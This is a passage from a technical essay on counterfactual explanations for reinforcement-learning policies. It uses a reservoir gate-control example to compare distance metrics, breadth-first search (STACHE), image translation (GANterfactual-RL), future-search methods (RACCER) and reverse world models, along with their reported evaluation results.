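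The penalised search can also settle on a state that is better than its immediate surroundings but not the nearest overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) calls stability a major concern with this approach. It also shows that combining a linear model with a weighted sum of changes gives a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. The reservoir formula is linear, but a neural network isn't. According to *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the exact problem for neural networks is generally NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

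Following slopes also requires access to $f$, and a purchased policy that returns only "hold" or "open" has no visible slope. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) recommends methods for such black boxes that need no slopes, including growing spheres. Gajcin and Dusparic describe this method as generating states near the original, then further and further away, until the output changes.

### Which variables to show and which to fix

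The smallest change to a policy's raw inputs that alters its action can be impossible for a person to interpret. Samadi and colleagues explain agents that receive four successive images of the road, and the smallest change to an image that flips the action is typically faint noise that a person can't see. They therefore train a small second network to imitate the agent from 24 readable values, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. They search over these values, redraw the resulting scene as images, and check that the original agent switches to the same action as the copy.

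The check is necessary because the copy is imperfect. Between 61% and 97% of candidates passed across three agents and three tasks (two driving tasks and Pong). This was despite the copies being able to earn nearly as much reward as the originals, and sometimes more. In the worst case, about two in five explanations would have been false without the check.

An operator can understand the reservoir's three variables as they are. If the policy received thirty days of readings from each gauge, someone would have to decide whether to show the operator all ninety numbers or a few summaries, such as the average river level over the past week. A program that works with summaries also has to convert them back into daily readings before it can run the policy.

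The designer then decides which variables the program may change. In lending, the usual candidates for exclusion are race and country of origin, and *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) adds a rule for variables that can change in only one direction, such as a person's level of education. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that in reinforcement learning the environment may fix some variables. If a game never moves its goal, the player can't act on an explanation that puts the goal somewhere else.

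Which variables to let vary depends on the operator's purpose. Nobody can change the inflow, but excluding every variable outside the operator's control would leave storage as the only possible explanation, and even storage responds slowly. An operator who wants to know when the gates will open should let storage vary and fix the other two variables. An operator who suspects the river gauge is wrong should let only the river level vary. The policy would have opened the gates if the river level had been 0.5 metres instead of 2.0, so a gauge error of 20 centimetres can't explain why they stayed shut.

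Variables also need limits. If the river stood at 3 metres today, the score would be 70, and storage would have to reach 102% to make up the difference. A program without an upper limit would report that figure. A program with a limit of 100% would have to change the forecast or the river level as well.

Categorical inputs cause a similar problem. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, which is coded as 0 or 1. The search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. Two runs take little computation, but a plant with ten pumps that are each on or off would need 1,024.

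### Scaling the variables

The reservoir's score is 12 points short of the threshold. It would reach the threshold if storage were 12 percentage points higher, forecast inflow were 60 cubic metres a second higher, or the river were 1.5 metres lower. The river change is numerically the smallest of the three, but it would be the largest, at 150, if the gauge reported centimetres.

The program can remove the units by dividing each change by the variable's typical spread. If the typical spreads are 10 points of storage, 40 cubic metres a second of inflow and 0.5 metres of river level, the changes measure 1.2, 1.5 and 3.0, so changing storage to 94% is the smallest single change.

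Wachter and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD) as the spread. To compute it, one finds the median of a variable's recorded values, takes each value's distance from that median, and then takes the median of those distances. The distance between two states is the sum of the scaled changes over all variables $k$:

$$d(s,s')=\sum_k \frac{|s_k-s'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

A few extreme floods in the records hardly affect the median absolute deviation (MAD), whereas they would inflate a standard deviation. However, the MAD is zero for any variable that has the same value in more than half of the records, as daily rainfall does in a dry region, so the program can't divide by it. *GeCo* (2021), a system for finding counterfactual explanations quickly, normally scales by the variable's range and mentions the MAD and the standard deviation as alternatives when the range is unknown.

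Scaling by spread requires data as well as access to the policy. *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models* (2019) raises this objection to the MAD, because someone who can only query a black box cannot calculate it. A utility usually has years of logs to calculate it from, but must decide which ones to use.

That decision can change the explanation even when the policy and today's state stay the same. Suppose the utility calculates the spreads from the wet season only, when inflow typically varies by 80 cubic metres a second instead of 40. An increase of 60 then measures 0.75, and the nearest single change becomes a forecast of 120 instead of 94% storage.

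Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their grade predictor. The network predicted above-average results for a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. They looked for the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction. With unscaled squared differences, the answer was a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 3.5 and 33.1. Minimizing the sum of MAD-scaled changes left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

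*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that scaling attributes by the distribution of the data is somewhat arbitrary for a person who has to act on the explanation. Two lenders might explain the same refusal differently just because they scaled the attributes differently. The paper proposes considering how hard each change would be to make in the real world, but concedes that this varies from person to person.

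Scaling changes by their cost doesn't suit operators well, because they rarely bear a cost for changing a variable. It is better to choose the scale to fit the operator's question. Dividing each change by the variable's usual spread makes sense for someone who wants to know how unusual a day would have to be for the gates to open. Someone looking for a bad reading should divide by the typical error of each reading instead. If storage readings are usually off by 1 point, forecasts by 30 cubic metres a second and river readings by 0.1 metres, the three changes measure 12, 2 and 15. The forecast is then by far the most likely to be wrong, although storage was the smallest change when measured by spread. Wachter and colleagues give some support for this use. They defend treating the variables as independent partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and they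 consider it sensible to assume that such errors are independent.

### Few changes or small ones

The distance also determines whether the program changes one variable a lot or several a little. With a sum of scaled changes, every additional unit adds the same amount to the distance, so the program puts the whole change into the variable that raises the score most per unit. With the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squares, the program tends to spread the change over several variables, because squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones with the same total.

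For the reservoir, the smallest Euclidean change raises storage by 6.7 points and the forecast by 21.3 cubic metres a second, and lowers the river by 0.13 metres. Under the usual spreads of 10, 40 and 0.5, the candidates compare as follows:

| Change | Variables changed | Sum of scaled changes | Euclidean distance | Largest scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage +12 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
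| Inflow +60 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| River −1.5 m | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| All three together | 3 | 1.47 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

An operator can remember "94% storage" far more easily than "88.7% storage, a forecast of 81.3 and a river at 1.87 metres". But only the second answer shows that modest changes in several variables are enough to open the gates. If the policy holds today, storage will be 88% tomorrow. If the forecast also rises to 90 by then, the policy will open the gates with the river still at 2.0 metres, which would surprise an operator who was waiting for 94%.

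*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* cites a rule of thumb that an explanation should change at most two variables. Following it in the reservoir example would make the overall change only slightly larger. Raising storage by 7.3 points and the forecast by 23.4 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.94, compared with 0.89 when all three variables change.

*GeCo* uses a weighted sum of the number of variables changed, the total change and the largest change, but someone still has to choose the weights. Another approach, growing spheres, first finds a nearby counterfactual state, then returns variables to their original values, starting with the smallest changes, for as long as the output stays changed. This only works if the state lies some way beyond the decision boundary. The three-variable change in the table lies exactly on the boundary, so restoring just the river level lowers the score to 88.9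 and the policy holds again.

These distances treat the variables as independent. The Mahalanobis distance, which *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists among the common choices, counts a change as smaller if the variables usually move together that way. If storage and forecast inflow had a correlation of 0.5, the smallest change to the reservoir's state would measure 0.74 instead of 0.89. But the operator would again get a combination of changes, and would need to know about the correlation to understand why that combination counts as small.

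Sparse explanations are hard to get in larger systems. Gajcin and colleagues tested four methods on a bike-sharing simulation with 38 variables. The sparsest method changed an average of 31% of the variables, or about 12, and took 191 seconds per explanation. The least sparse changed 69%, or about 26, but produced each explanation in under a millisecond after more than half a day of training. Three of the four methods, including the sparsest, search for states by running the simulator forward. Even a short run changes many variables at once, because bikes are moved and customers are served. Twelve changes are too many to take in at a glance, so an operator would probably need a summary.

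### An exact search through neighbouring states

Saulières found only five methods that explain an agent's action through counterfactual states. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) has since added one that only needs to query the policy, without using gradients or training a copy of it. The method works on deterministic policies and requires the state to consist of discrete variables.

The user first describes the state as a list of variables and marks each as numerical, like a position, or categorical, like a colour. The distance between two states adds up the differences in the numerical variables and counts 1 for each categorical variable that differs:

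$$d(s,s')=\sum_{j\in N}|x_j-x'_j|+\sum_{j\in C}\mathbb{1}[x_j\neq x'_j]$$

$N$ and $C$ are the sets of numerical and categorical variables, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Two states are neighbours if they are one unit apart.

The program then carries out a breadth-first search, which examines all states one step away before any that are two steps away:

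1. It puts the actual state in a queue.
2. It takes the next state from the queue and asks the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as in the actual state, the program adds the state to the robustness region and puts any neighbours it hasn't seen yet at the end of the queue.
4. If the action is different, the program records a counterfactual state and doesn't search beyond it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

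This search always finds the nearest counterfactual state. Suppose that state is six units away. The program can reach it by changing one variable by one unit at a time, and every state on the way is less than six units from the start. The policy must choose the original action in all of these intermediate states, because otherwise one of them would be the nearest counterfactual state. The program therefore searches beyond each of them and reaches the counterfactual state on the sixth step. The same argument applies to any other counterfactual state six units away, so the search finds all ties.

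The argument assumes that the program may query every combination of values. If the user excludes some combinations as impossible, the short path may be blocked, and the program could reach the nearest state late or not at all. The guarantee also holds only when any different action will do. If an operator wants a state where the policy opens the gate fully, the nearest one may lie behind states where the policy opens it halfway, and step 4 stops the search there. A program could continue through those states until it finds the target action, but it would need more queries.

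To use the method on the reservoir, someone has to divide each variable into steps. If the steps are 1 point of storage, 10 cubic metres a second of inflow and 0.1 metres of river level, altering the action takes 12 steps of storage alone, 6 of inflow alone or 15 of river level alone. The nearest counterfactual state is the one with an inflow forecast of 120 cubic metres a second. If the storage steps were 5 points instead, the nearest states would be three steps away and all of them would have more storage. An exact search therefore still depends on how the variables are scaled, because the step sizes weight the variables as the spreads did.

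### What the robustness region adds

A nearest counterfactual state shows one place where the decision changes, while the robustness region shows which state variables can change, and by how much, before the policy chooses a different action. Elashkin and Grumberg tested both on Taxi, a standard benchmark in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, which gives 500 combinations.

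In one state, the taxi is at the landmark where the passenger is waiting, and the fully trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region contains 3 states, which differ only in the destination. The missing fourth destination is presumably the landmark where the passenger is waiting, since that trip never occurs in the game. If the taxi is one cell away or the passenger is waiting elsewhere, the agent drives instead. In another state, the taxi has to go south to reach the passenger, and the region contains 125 states. The agent still goes south for many combinations of passenger location and destination, as long as the taxi is in the upper part of the grid.

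Both sizes fit what the agent is doing, because a pickup only works in the passenger's exact location, while driving south is right in many situations. A large region therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is good. In the pickup state, an untrained agent drove north into a wall, and its region had 9 states, three times as many as the trained agent's. In the other state, a half-trained agent drove north, away from the passenger, and its region had only one state.

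The second test used MiniGrid, where an agent in a small empty room turns and moves forward until it reaches a goal. For one state, the region where the agent moves forward contained 16 states and formed a corridor towards the goal. For another, it contained only 2, and placing the agent one cell further up made it turn right instead. Elashkin and Grumberg call the second decision brittle and interpret it as a lack of confidence in that part of the room.

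This conclusion seems too strong. An empty room has several equally short routes, so an agent may switch between them from cell to cell without harm. The taxi's pickup also had a tiny region, which was a sign of precision. To tell a harmless tiny region from a faulty one, an operator has to look at the neighbouring states and judge whether the new actions are sensible. An experienced reservoir operator could do this, and would see at once that something was wrong if the policy held at 82% storage, opened at 83% and held again at 84%.

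The search needs far more queries as the number of variables grows. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that maps only part of the region, stopping once it has examined every state at the distance of the nearest counterfactual state. With the first set of reservoir steps, this version would need at most 377 queries. With 38 numerical variables, as many as the bike-sharing state has, about 292 million states lie within the same six steps. The full version has to visit the whole region, which for the reservoir means many thousands of states where the policy holds.

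The results also depend on the variables the user chooses. In Taxi, moving the passenger to any other landmark counts as one unit, however far away, while moving the taxi across the grid counts as four. Describing the same game with different variables would produce different neighbours, and possibly a different nearest state. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that using raw pixels would make the explanations harder to interpret.

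The program also queries the policy in states that may never occur. Only 404 of Taxi's 500 states are reachable in the game, but the search does not distinguish them from the other 96. Including unreachable states is useful for checking how the policy would respond to a faulty sensor, which can report combinations the real system never produces. It is less useful to an operator who wants to know when the gates will open, because the nearest state where the action changes may be one the reservoir never reaches.

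## Keeping to situations the system could reach

The policy would have opened the gates at 94% storage, but the reservoir is at 82%, and storage can't rise 12 points at once. With an inflow of 60 cubic metres a second, storage rises six points a day, so the policy will keep the gates closed today and tomorrow and open them the day after. For an operator who has to warn people downstream, "in two days, if the inflow stays at 60" is more useful than "at 94%".

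The inflow may not stay at 60. Suppose that each day it has a 0.7 probability of matching the forecast and is otherwise only 20 cubic metres a second, which adds two points to storage. The forecast stays at 60 and the river at 2.0 metres. Storage then reaches 94% on the second day only if the full inflow arrives on both days, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that the gates have opened by the third day is 78%. By the fourth day it is 99%, because one day of full inflow and three of low inflow are enough to add the missing 12 points. An operator who announced a release in two days would be wrong about half the time, but would almost always be right to say that it would happen within four days.

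Plausibility and reachability are different requirements. Storage of 102% is implausible, because the reservoir would spill first. Storage of 94% is plausible but would take two days to reach. A river level of 0.5 metres may be plausible too, but if the river returns to 2.0 metres whenever the gates are shut, no series of actions will lower it to 0.5 metres.

Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a counterfactual state should be close to the actual state in time, not in the values of its variables. The policy must choose the target action in the counterfactual state, and a series of actions must lead there from the actual state or a recent one. The series should be short, likely under the policy, and able to reach the counterfactual state reliably despite chance. She gives the example of a patient whose treatment has a 10%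 chance of full recovery and a 50% chance of moderate recovery. If the patient could go home after a moderate recovery, an explanation that shows a full recovery is misleading about what the treatment can do.

Gajcin doesn't require that the user be able to bring about the state. A farmer can't change the temperature, but learns something from hearing that the agent would have advised less watering on a warmer day. Similarly, an operator can't control the rain, but learns something from hearing what the agent would have done if the rain had been different.

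### Generating states that look real

One way to avoid impossible states is to train a neural network on recorded states until it can produce new ones that resemble them. Researchers first did this for video games.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wanted a tool for acceptance testing. A user would watch a replay of the agent, pause at an important moment, and ask for a similar image in which the agent acts differently. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, and the generated image shows that it would move right if one particular enemy were missing.

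Their method trains an encoder $E$, which compresses a picture $s$ into a short list of numbers, and a generator $G$, which redraws the picture from that list and from the agent's action probabilities $p(s)$. Training minimises the average difference between the original and the redrawn picture over a set $X$ of recorded states:

$$L_{AE}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s\in X}\big\|G(E(s),p(s))-s\big\|_2^2$$

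A generator trained to redraw the picture from $E(s)$ and the action probabilities can ignore the probabilities if $E(s)$ already contains everything it needs. Olson and colleagues therefore add a third network to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail. The encoder then keeps the parts of the scene that don't affect the action. The generator has to fill in the rest from the action probabilities, so it produces a different picture when given different probabilities.

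Another network learns which values normally occur in the agent's last hidden layer. Starting from the actual values, the program moves in small steps through the space of values this network has learned until the target action becomes more likely, and then draws the picture. It can't set the target action's probability straight to 100%, because the agent may never produce such probabilities and the picture may look wrong.

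The method needs access to the agent's internal network, which rules out most purchased policies. A more basic weakness is that nothing in the training checks whether the agent chooses the target action in the new picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *GANterfactual-RL* on five agents for Pacman and Space Invaders, and the agent chose the target action in only 17% to 28% of the pictures. Saulières reproduces one picture that is supposed to explain why Ms Pacman would move left, but she has disappeared from it.

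Huber and colleagues treat generating counterfactuals as image translation, the technique used to turn a horse in a photograph into a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. In their method, GANterfactual-RL, each action defines a domain containing all the states in which the agent chooses that action. To explain why the agent went left and not right, the program translates the picture of the state from the "left" domain into the "right" domain.

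The method uses an existing design for translating between several domains, StarGAN. A generator $G(s,a')$ produces a new picture from the original and the target action. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real pictures from generated ones and to predict which action the agent would take. The generator minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L_G=L_{adv}+\lambda_{cls}L_{cls}+\lambda_{rec}L_{rec},\qquad L_{rec}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|s-G(G(s,a'),a)\big\|_1$$

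$L_{adv}$ falls when the discriminator classifies the picture as real, and $L_{cls}$ falls when it assigns the picture to the target action. $L_{rec}$ measures how much the picture has changed after the program translates it to the target action $a'$ and back to the original action $a$. This discourages changes unrelated to the action. The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of the last two terms.

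The method needs only a record of states and actions, but the record must be varied. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time so that it would reach unusual states, then deleted the random actions from the record. For Pacman, they also removed duplicates and trimmed the record until each action had the same number of examples. Without this cleaning, the share of pictures that produced the target action fell from 59% to 45% for one Pacman agent.

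With cleaned records, the share was between 46% and 59% for the three Pacman agents. For the two Space Invaders agents, whose records Huber and colleagues neither balanced nor cleared of duplicates, it was 53% and 70%. These shares are much higher than the older method's, and the agents had five or six actions to choose from. But a program that showed every picture without checking would still give a false explanation in 30% to 54% of cases. GANterfactual-RL takes about a hundredth of a second per picture, so the program can easily run the policy on each one and discard the failures.

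Even this check is imperfect for games. The agents receive four successive frames, which show how things are moving, but the generator produces only one. Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of that frame, so they tested the agent on a scene in which nothing moves.

Neither method takes time into account. In an example from Huber and colleagues, Pacman does not take the shortest route to a pill, but does take it in a generated picture without the nearby ghost. The game may offer no way to remove the ghost at that moment. The picture still shows a viewer who wonders about the detour that the agent was avoiding the ghost and had not overlooked the shorter route. It would not help a viewer who wants to know when the agent will turn towards the pill.

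Errors are also easier to spot in pictures than in lists of numbers. Some participants in the study by Huber and colleagues complained about visual artefacts, and a smeared ghost is easy to see. A wrong number in a list of 38 readings is hard to notice, so an operator would need a program that checks the generated values against the rules of the plant.

### Searching the futures that can follow

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, look for actions that lead to a counterfactual state instead of constructing the state directly. Their program runs the environment forward from the actual state, so every state it finds is one that the simulator can produce. It prefers sequences that are short, that the policy is likely to follow, and that lead to the target action despite chance. In the form that Gajcin gives in her thesis, the program minimises

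$$L=\alpha\,D+\beta\,(1-F)+\gamma\,(1-C)$$

$D$ is the number of actions divided by the maximum allowed. $F$, which Gajcin and Dusparic call fidelity, measures how likely the policy is to choose these actions itself. $C$ is the probability that the policy chooses the target action at the end of the sequence. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term.

Requiring fidelity rules out explanations that rely on behaviour the agent rarely or never shows. Suppose an agent can pick up a red or a blue key but strongly prefers the blue one. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be correct, but this agent hardly ever picks up the red key.

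In the reservoir, with a maximum of five days and $F$ as the probability that the policy chooses every action in the sequence, the candidates compare as follows:

| Plan | $D$ | $1-F$ | $1-C$ | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for two days | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Hold for three days | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 1.31 |
| Hold for four days | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.59 |

Holding for longer makes it more certain that storage ends at 94% or more. But the policy would often have opened the gates before the third or fourth day, so the longer plans have low fidelity. With equal weights, the program reports the two-day plan, which fails about half the time. If certainty counts five times as much, the losses become 2.95, 2.17 and 1.62, and the program reports the four-day plan. An operator can't know which weights are right, so it would be more useful to show the chance of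 the gates opening by each day.

RACCER's estimate of fidelity is also questionable for agents that learn action values. It converts the values into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

An agent that always picks the highest-valued action will choose one worth 9 over one worth 8, but softmax gives the better action a probability of only 73%. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged but raise that probability to more than 99.99%. So fidelity depends partly on the units of the reward, and fidelity scores from different systems aren't comparable.

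The reservoir problem has two actions, so there are only 32 possible five-day plans, which a computer can try instantly. The bike-sharing agent has 250 actions and almost a trillion possible five-step plans. RACCER therefore builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the actual state, and concentrates its search on the promising branches. In each round, the program follows the tree down to a state from which it hasn't yet tried any actions, tries every action there, and adds the resulting states. If an action can have several results, the program samples from them. It then replays the path to each new state several times to estimate how often the policy ends up choosing the target action, scores the path, and updates the scores of all the branches above it.

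On its way down the tree, the program chooses at each state $n$ the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left\{\bar v(n,a)+k\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}}\right\}$$

Here $\bar v(n,a)$ is the average score of the states that action $a$ has led to, $N(n)$ is the number of visits to $n$, and $N(n,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ there. The square root is large for actions the program has rarely tried, and the constant $k$ determines how much it explores. After a fixed number of rounds, the program discards all states in which the policy doesn't choose the target action and returns the best of the rest.

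Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on two small grids with 300 rounds, 10 replays per path and up to 20 actions. In the first, the agent must shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back at random. In the second, it crosses a frozen lake where some moves fail. The counterfactual states were about three actions away on average. Repeating the same actions led to the target action 82% of the time in the first grid and 92% in the second.

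They also ran GANterfactual-RL on both grids and found almost none of the states it generated among those that could follow from the actual state. In the dragon game, 24% of the generated states broke the rules, often because the method had added or removed trees and walls. The comparison favours RACCER, which optimises the measures on which it scores better, whereas Huber and colleagues designed their method for images. Still, it shows that a state can look realistic and obey every rule but be one the agent can't reach.

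Because RACCER considers only situations the system could reach, it doesn't always find an answer. It found none for 25% of the questions in the dragon game and 19% on the lake. In most of these cases, no answer existed. For example, if the dragon is on the far right, a well-trained agent never needs to go left, so there is no future in which it does. When an answer did exist, RACCER missed it in 43 of 420 cases in the dragon game and 5 of 328 on the lake. It would be valuable for an operator to know that "the policy won't open the gates in any future within the next five days", but after an incomplete search the program should report only that it found no such future.

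Operators are most likely to ask questions when a policy behaves badly, so poorly trained agents are a relevant test as well as a harder one. When Gajcin and Dusparic trained agents for a tenth of the usual time, the share of GANterfactual-RL's states that obeyed the rules of the dragon game fell from 76% to 47%. They suggest that poorly trained agents act partly at random, which makes the domains that the method translates between less distinct. RACCER's states remained as easy to reach as before, but on the lake it now produced answers to only 44% of the questions.

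### Forward and backward versions

The tree search is slow, returns one state per question, and searches only forward in time. Gajcin's thesis adds two versions that replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and mutates action sequences as ACTER does. The algorithm doesn't need weights for length, fidelity and certainty, because it keeps every sequence that no other sequence beats on all three. For the reservoir, it could return both the two-day plan and the four-day plan.

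RACCER-Advance starts from the actual state and answers questions such as "When will the gates open?" RACCER-Rewind goes back a fixed number of steps and searches for a different past that would have led to the target action now. It measures how far back the first changed action is and favors recent changes. Gajcin bases this preference on psychology studies finding that people who imagine a different outcome tend to change the most recent events.

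Suppose storage was 88% two days ago and staff opened the gates by hand. Inflow was only 20 cubic metres a second on that day and the next, so storage fell to 80% and then rose to today's 82%. A backward search would try leaving the gates shut. If it drew the weather at random, storage today would be 94% or more unless inflow was low on both days, so the policy would now open the gates with a probability of 0.91.

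But inflow was actually low on both days. Had the gates stayed shut, storage would have been 92% today, and the policy would still have held. RACCER-Rewind averages over possible weather, so its answer is what usually follows from leaving the gates shut. An operator who wants to know whether the manual release caused today's decision has to replay the recorded inflow.

All versions of RACCER need a simulator that the program can set to any chosen state. They also need either the probability of each action or the action values, and a vendor may not supply either. Gajcin acknowledges that the method can't be used directly when only recorded data are available.

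### Running a world model backwards

Some agents learn their own simulator, called a world model. This neural network predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the agent can practise on it instead of the real system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network, the reverse model, which predicts in the opposite direction. The user names the action they expected. The world model predicts the state $s_{t+1}$ that this action would have led to, and the reverse model then predicts a state $s_t$ from which the agent would have reached $s_{t+1}$ by taking that action.

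Training the reverse model requires little extra work because the agent's training already stores sequences of observations and actions. Singh and colleagues feed these sequences to the reverse model in reverse order, without the rewards, and pair each observation with the action that came before it.

It isn't obvious why this should reveal anything about the policy, since the network learns only what usually comes before what. The policy enters through the training data. By Bayes' rule,

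$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1},a_t)\;\propto\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;\rho(s_t)$$

where $\rho(s_t)$ is how often state $s_t$ occurs in the data. The factor $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ favours states in which the agent really chose the action, and $\rho$ favours familiar ones. However, the data also contain actions from early in training, when the agent behaved differently, so the prediction reflects a mixture of old and new policies.

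Singh and colleagues tested the method in a virtual kitchen where the agent makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. They deliberately trained the agents in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The agent went wrong, and the reverse model produced a picture of the kitchen the agent was used to. Comparing this picture with the real scene helped people find the cause. A user could then put the object back, so even someone who can't retrain the agent can act on the explanation.

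They tested the pictures on people but do not report checking whether the agent chooses the expected action in the states shown. An operator would want that check. In the reservoir example, if the gates open today with an inflow of 60, storage falls to 78% tomorrow. Storage of 78% after a day of release with the same inflow can only have come from 82%, the actual value, at which the policy holds. The reverse model would therefore have to change another variable, such as the river level. If the training data never included a low enough river level, the model's answer would be a guess.

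Singh and colleagues similarly write that the reverse model depends on how well the agent and the forward model have been trained, and that states far from the agent's routine may require extra exploration during training. The method therefore seems best suited to finding out what has changed in a familiar environment, and less suited to rare events such as floods, when operators most need an explanation.

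### Four methods on one bike-sharing system

Gajcin and colleagues compared generation and search in EARL, a Python library that provides a common interface for GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER. They rewrote GANterfactual-RL to accept lists of numbers instead of images and ran all four methods on their simulation of five docking stations. They selected 100 of the 306 states from a run, choosing those in which the best and the worst action differed greatly. They counted any change of action as a counterfactual.

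| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States explained | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | 14 to 16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of variables changed | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The search methods score 100% on plausibility because the simulator produced every state they considered. The 82% for GANterfactual-RL is probably too high. Gajcin and colleagues counted a state as plausible if no station held or lent out more bikes than its capacity, or had a shortage as large as its capacity. They didn't check whether the number of bikes in the whole system added up, or whether the agent could reach the state. Discarding the implausible states, as they recommend, would reduce the share of states that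 GANterfactual-RL explains from 99% to about 81%.

The paper's text and its results table contradict each other on proximity, which measures how similar the values are overall. According to the text, the tree search does slightly better than the others, but in the table, where higher is better, it has the lowest score, 0.557 against 0.567 for GANterfactual-RL. The gap is too small to matter, but it leaves the number of variables changed as the only support for the claim that search finds more similar states. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on users, and they don't report how many actions it took to reach the states or how reliably those actions led there.

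Gajcin's thesis does give such figures for an earlier version of the bike-sharing test, and they are discouraging. The program had to find states in which the agent would take a particular target action, chosen from the four it used most often. RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind again found a plausible state every time, in about two minutes. But the states were always five actions away, the maximum allowed, and the average certainty was 0.00, meaning that repeating the same actions almost never led to the target action again. In the smaller test environments, certainty was between 0.25 and 0.62.

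GANterfactual-RL also did poorly in the earlier test, where only 39% of its states were plausible. The two tests used different reward functions, so the target action may not account for the whole difference. Gajcin suspects that the search did poorly because there are so many actions, since the agent chooses any particular one of the 250 in only a small share of states. This matters for operators, who usually have a particular action in mind. They could make the search easier by asking a broader question, such as when the agent will send any bikes to station 4, instead of when it will send exactly seven from station 2.

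### Choosing a method

GANterfactual-RL seems to suit a plant with good records and no simulator, but it needs many records. Gajcin and colleagues trained it on 500,000 samples. A traffic signal controller that decides every five seconds produces that many in 29 days, but a reservoir policy that decides once a day would take almost 1,400 years. A smaller data set might be enough for three variables, but the policy may open the gates on only a few days a year, and no utility would let it act at random a fifth of the time to add variety. For slow systems, the data would have to come from a simulator, which could instead be used to search for counterfactuals directly.

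An operator with a short record and no simulator can still look up the most similar day on which the policy did open the gates. Olson and colleagues used recorded pictures from the game in this way as a baseline. Their generated pictures were better at helping people spot a faulty agent, but a recorded day has the advantage of having really happened.

| What is available | Time to decide | Reasonable choice |
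|---|---|---|
| A simulator that can start from any state | Minutes or more | RACCER-Advance for what is coming, RACCER-Rewind for how the system got here |
| A large and varied record, or images | Seconds | GANterfactual-RL, with checks on the action and on the plant's rules |
| An agent that already has a world model | Seconds | A reverse world model, with a check on the action |
| A short record only | Any | The most similar recorded day with the target action |

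A simulator's errors carry over into the explanations. If the simulated inflow is too regular, paths will appear more certain than they are. Simulator speed also matters, because RACCER replays every path many times. On a simulated highway, it needed up to 492 seconds per explanation. An operator who has to respond within a minute can't wait that long, although the program could search in advance from the states predicted for the next hour.

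The reservoir operator has a day, and the simulator is a single line of arithmetic, so a program could try all 32 plans for the next five days under every combination of full and low inflow. That takes 1,024 short calculations. The program could then report that the gates will open in two days at the earliest and almost certainly within four.

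## Judging what an explanation tells and what it leaves out

An operator is told that the policy would have opened the gates at 94% storage. If the program ran the policy on that state to check, the operator knows that the policy opens the gates when storage is at 94%, the forecast is 60 cubic metres a second and the river is at 2.0 metres. The operator also knows that the policy keeps the gates closed in today's state. The explanation does not show what the policy would do in any other state.

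Most people will fill the gap with a rule, such as "the gates open once storage reaches 94%". Imagine a storage-only policy that really follows this rule and ignores the forecast and the river. It holds today, and the smallest change that would make it open the gates is a rise to 94%, so its explanation is the same as the actual policy's. The two policies differ once another variable moves:

| Storage | Forecast | River | Actual policy | Storage-only policy |
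|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 60 | 2.0 m | hold (score 78) | hold |
| 94% | 60 | 2.0 m | open (score 90) | open |
| 82% | 150 | 2.0 m | open (score 96) | hold |
| 94% | 60 | 3.0 m | hold (score 82) | open |

An operator who believed the storage-only rule would be surprised by a release when the forecast jumps to 150, and would wrongly expect one at 94% storage when the river is at 3 metres.

If the program tried every storage level in turn, the operator also knows that the policy holds at all levels between 82% and 94%.

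### How far a few answers pin down the policy

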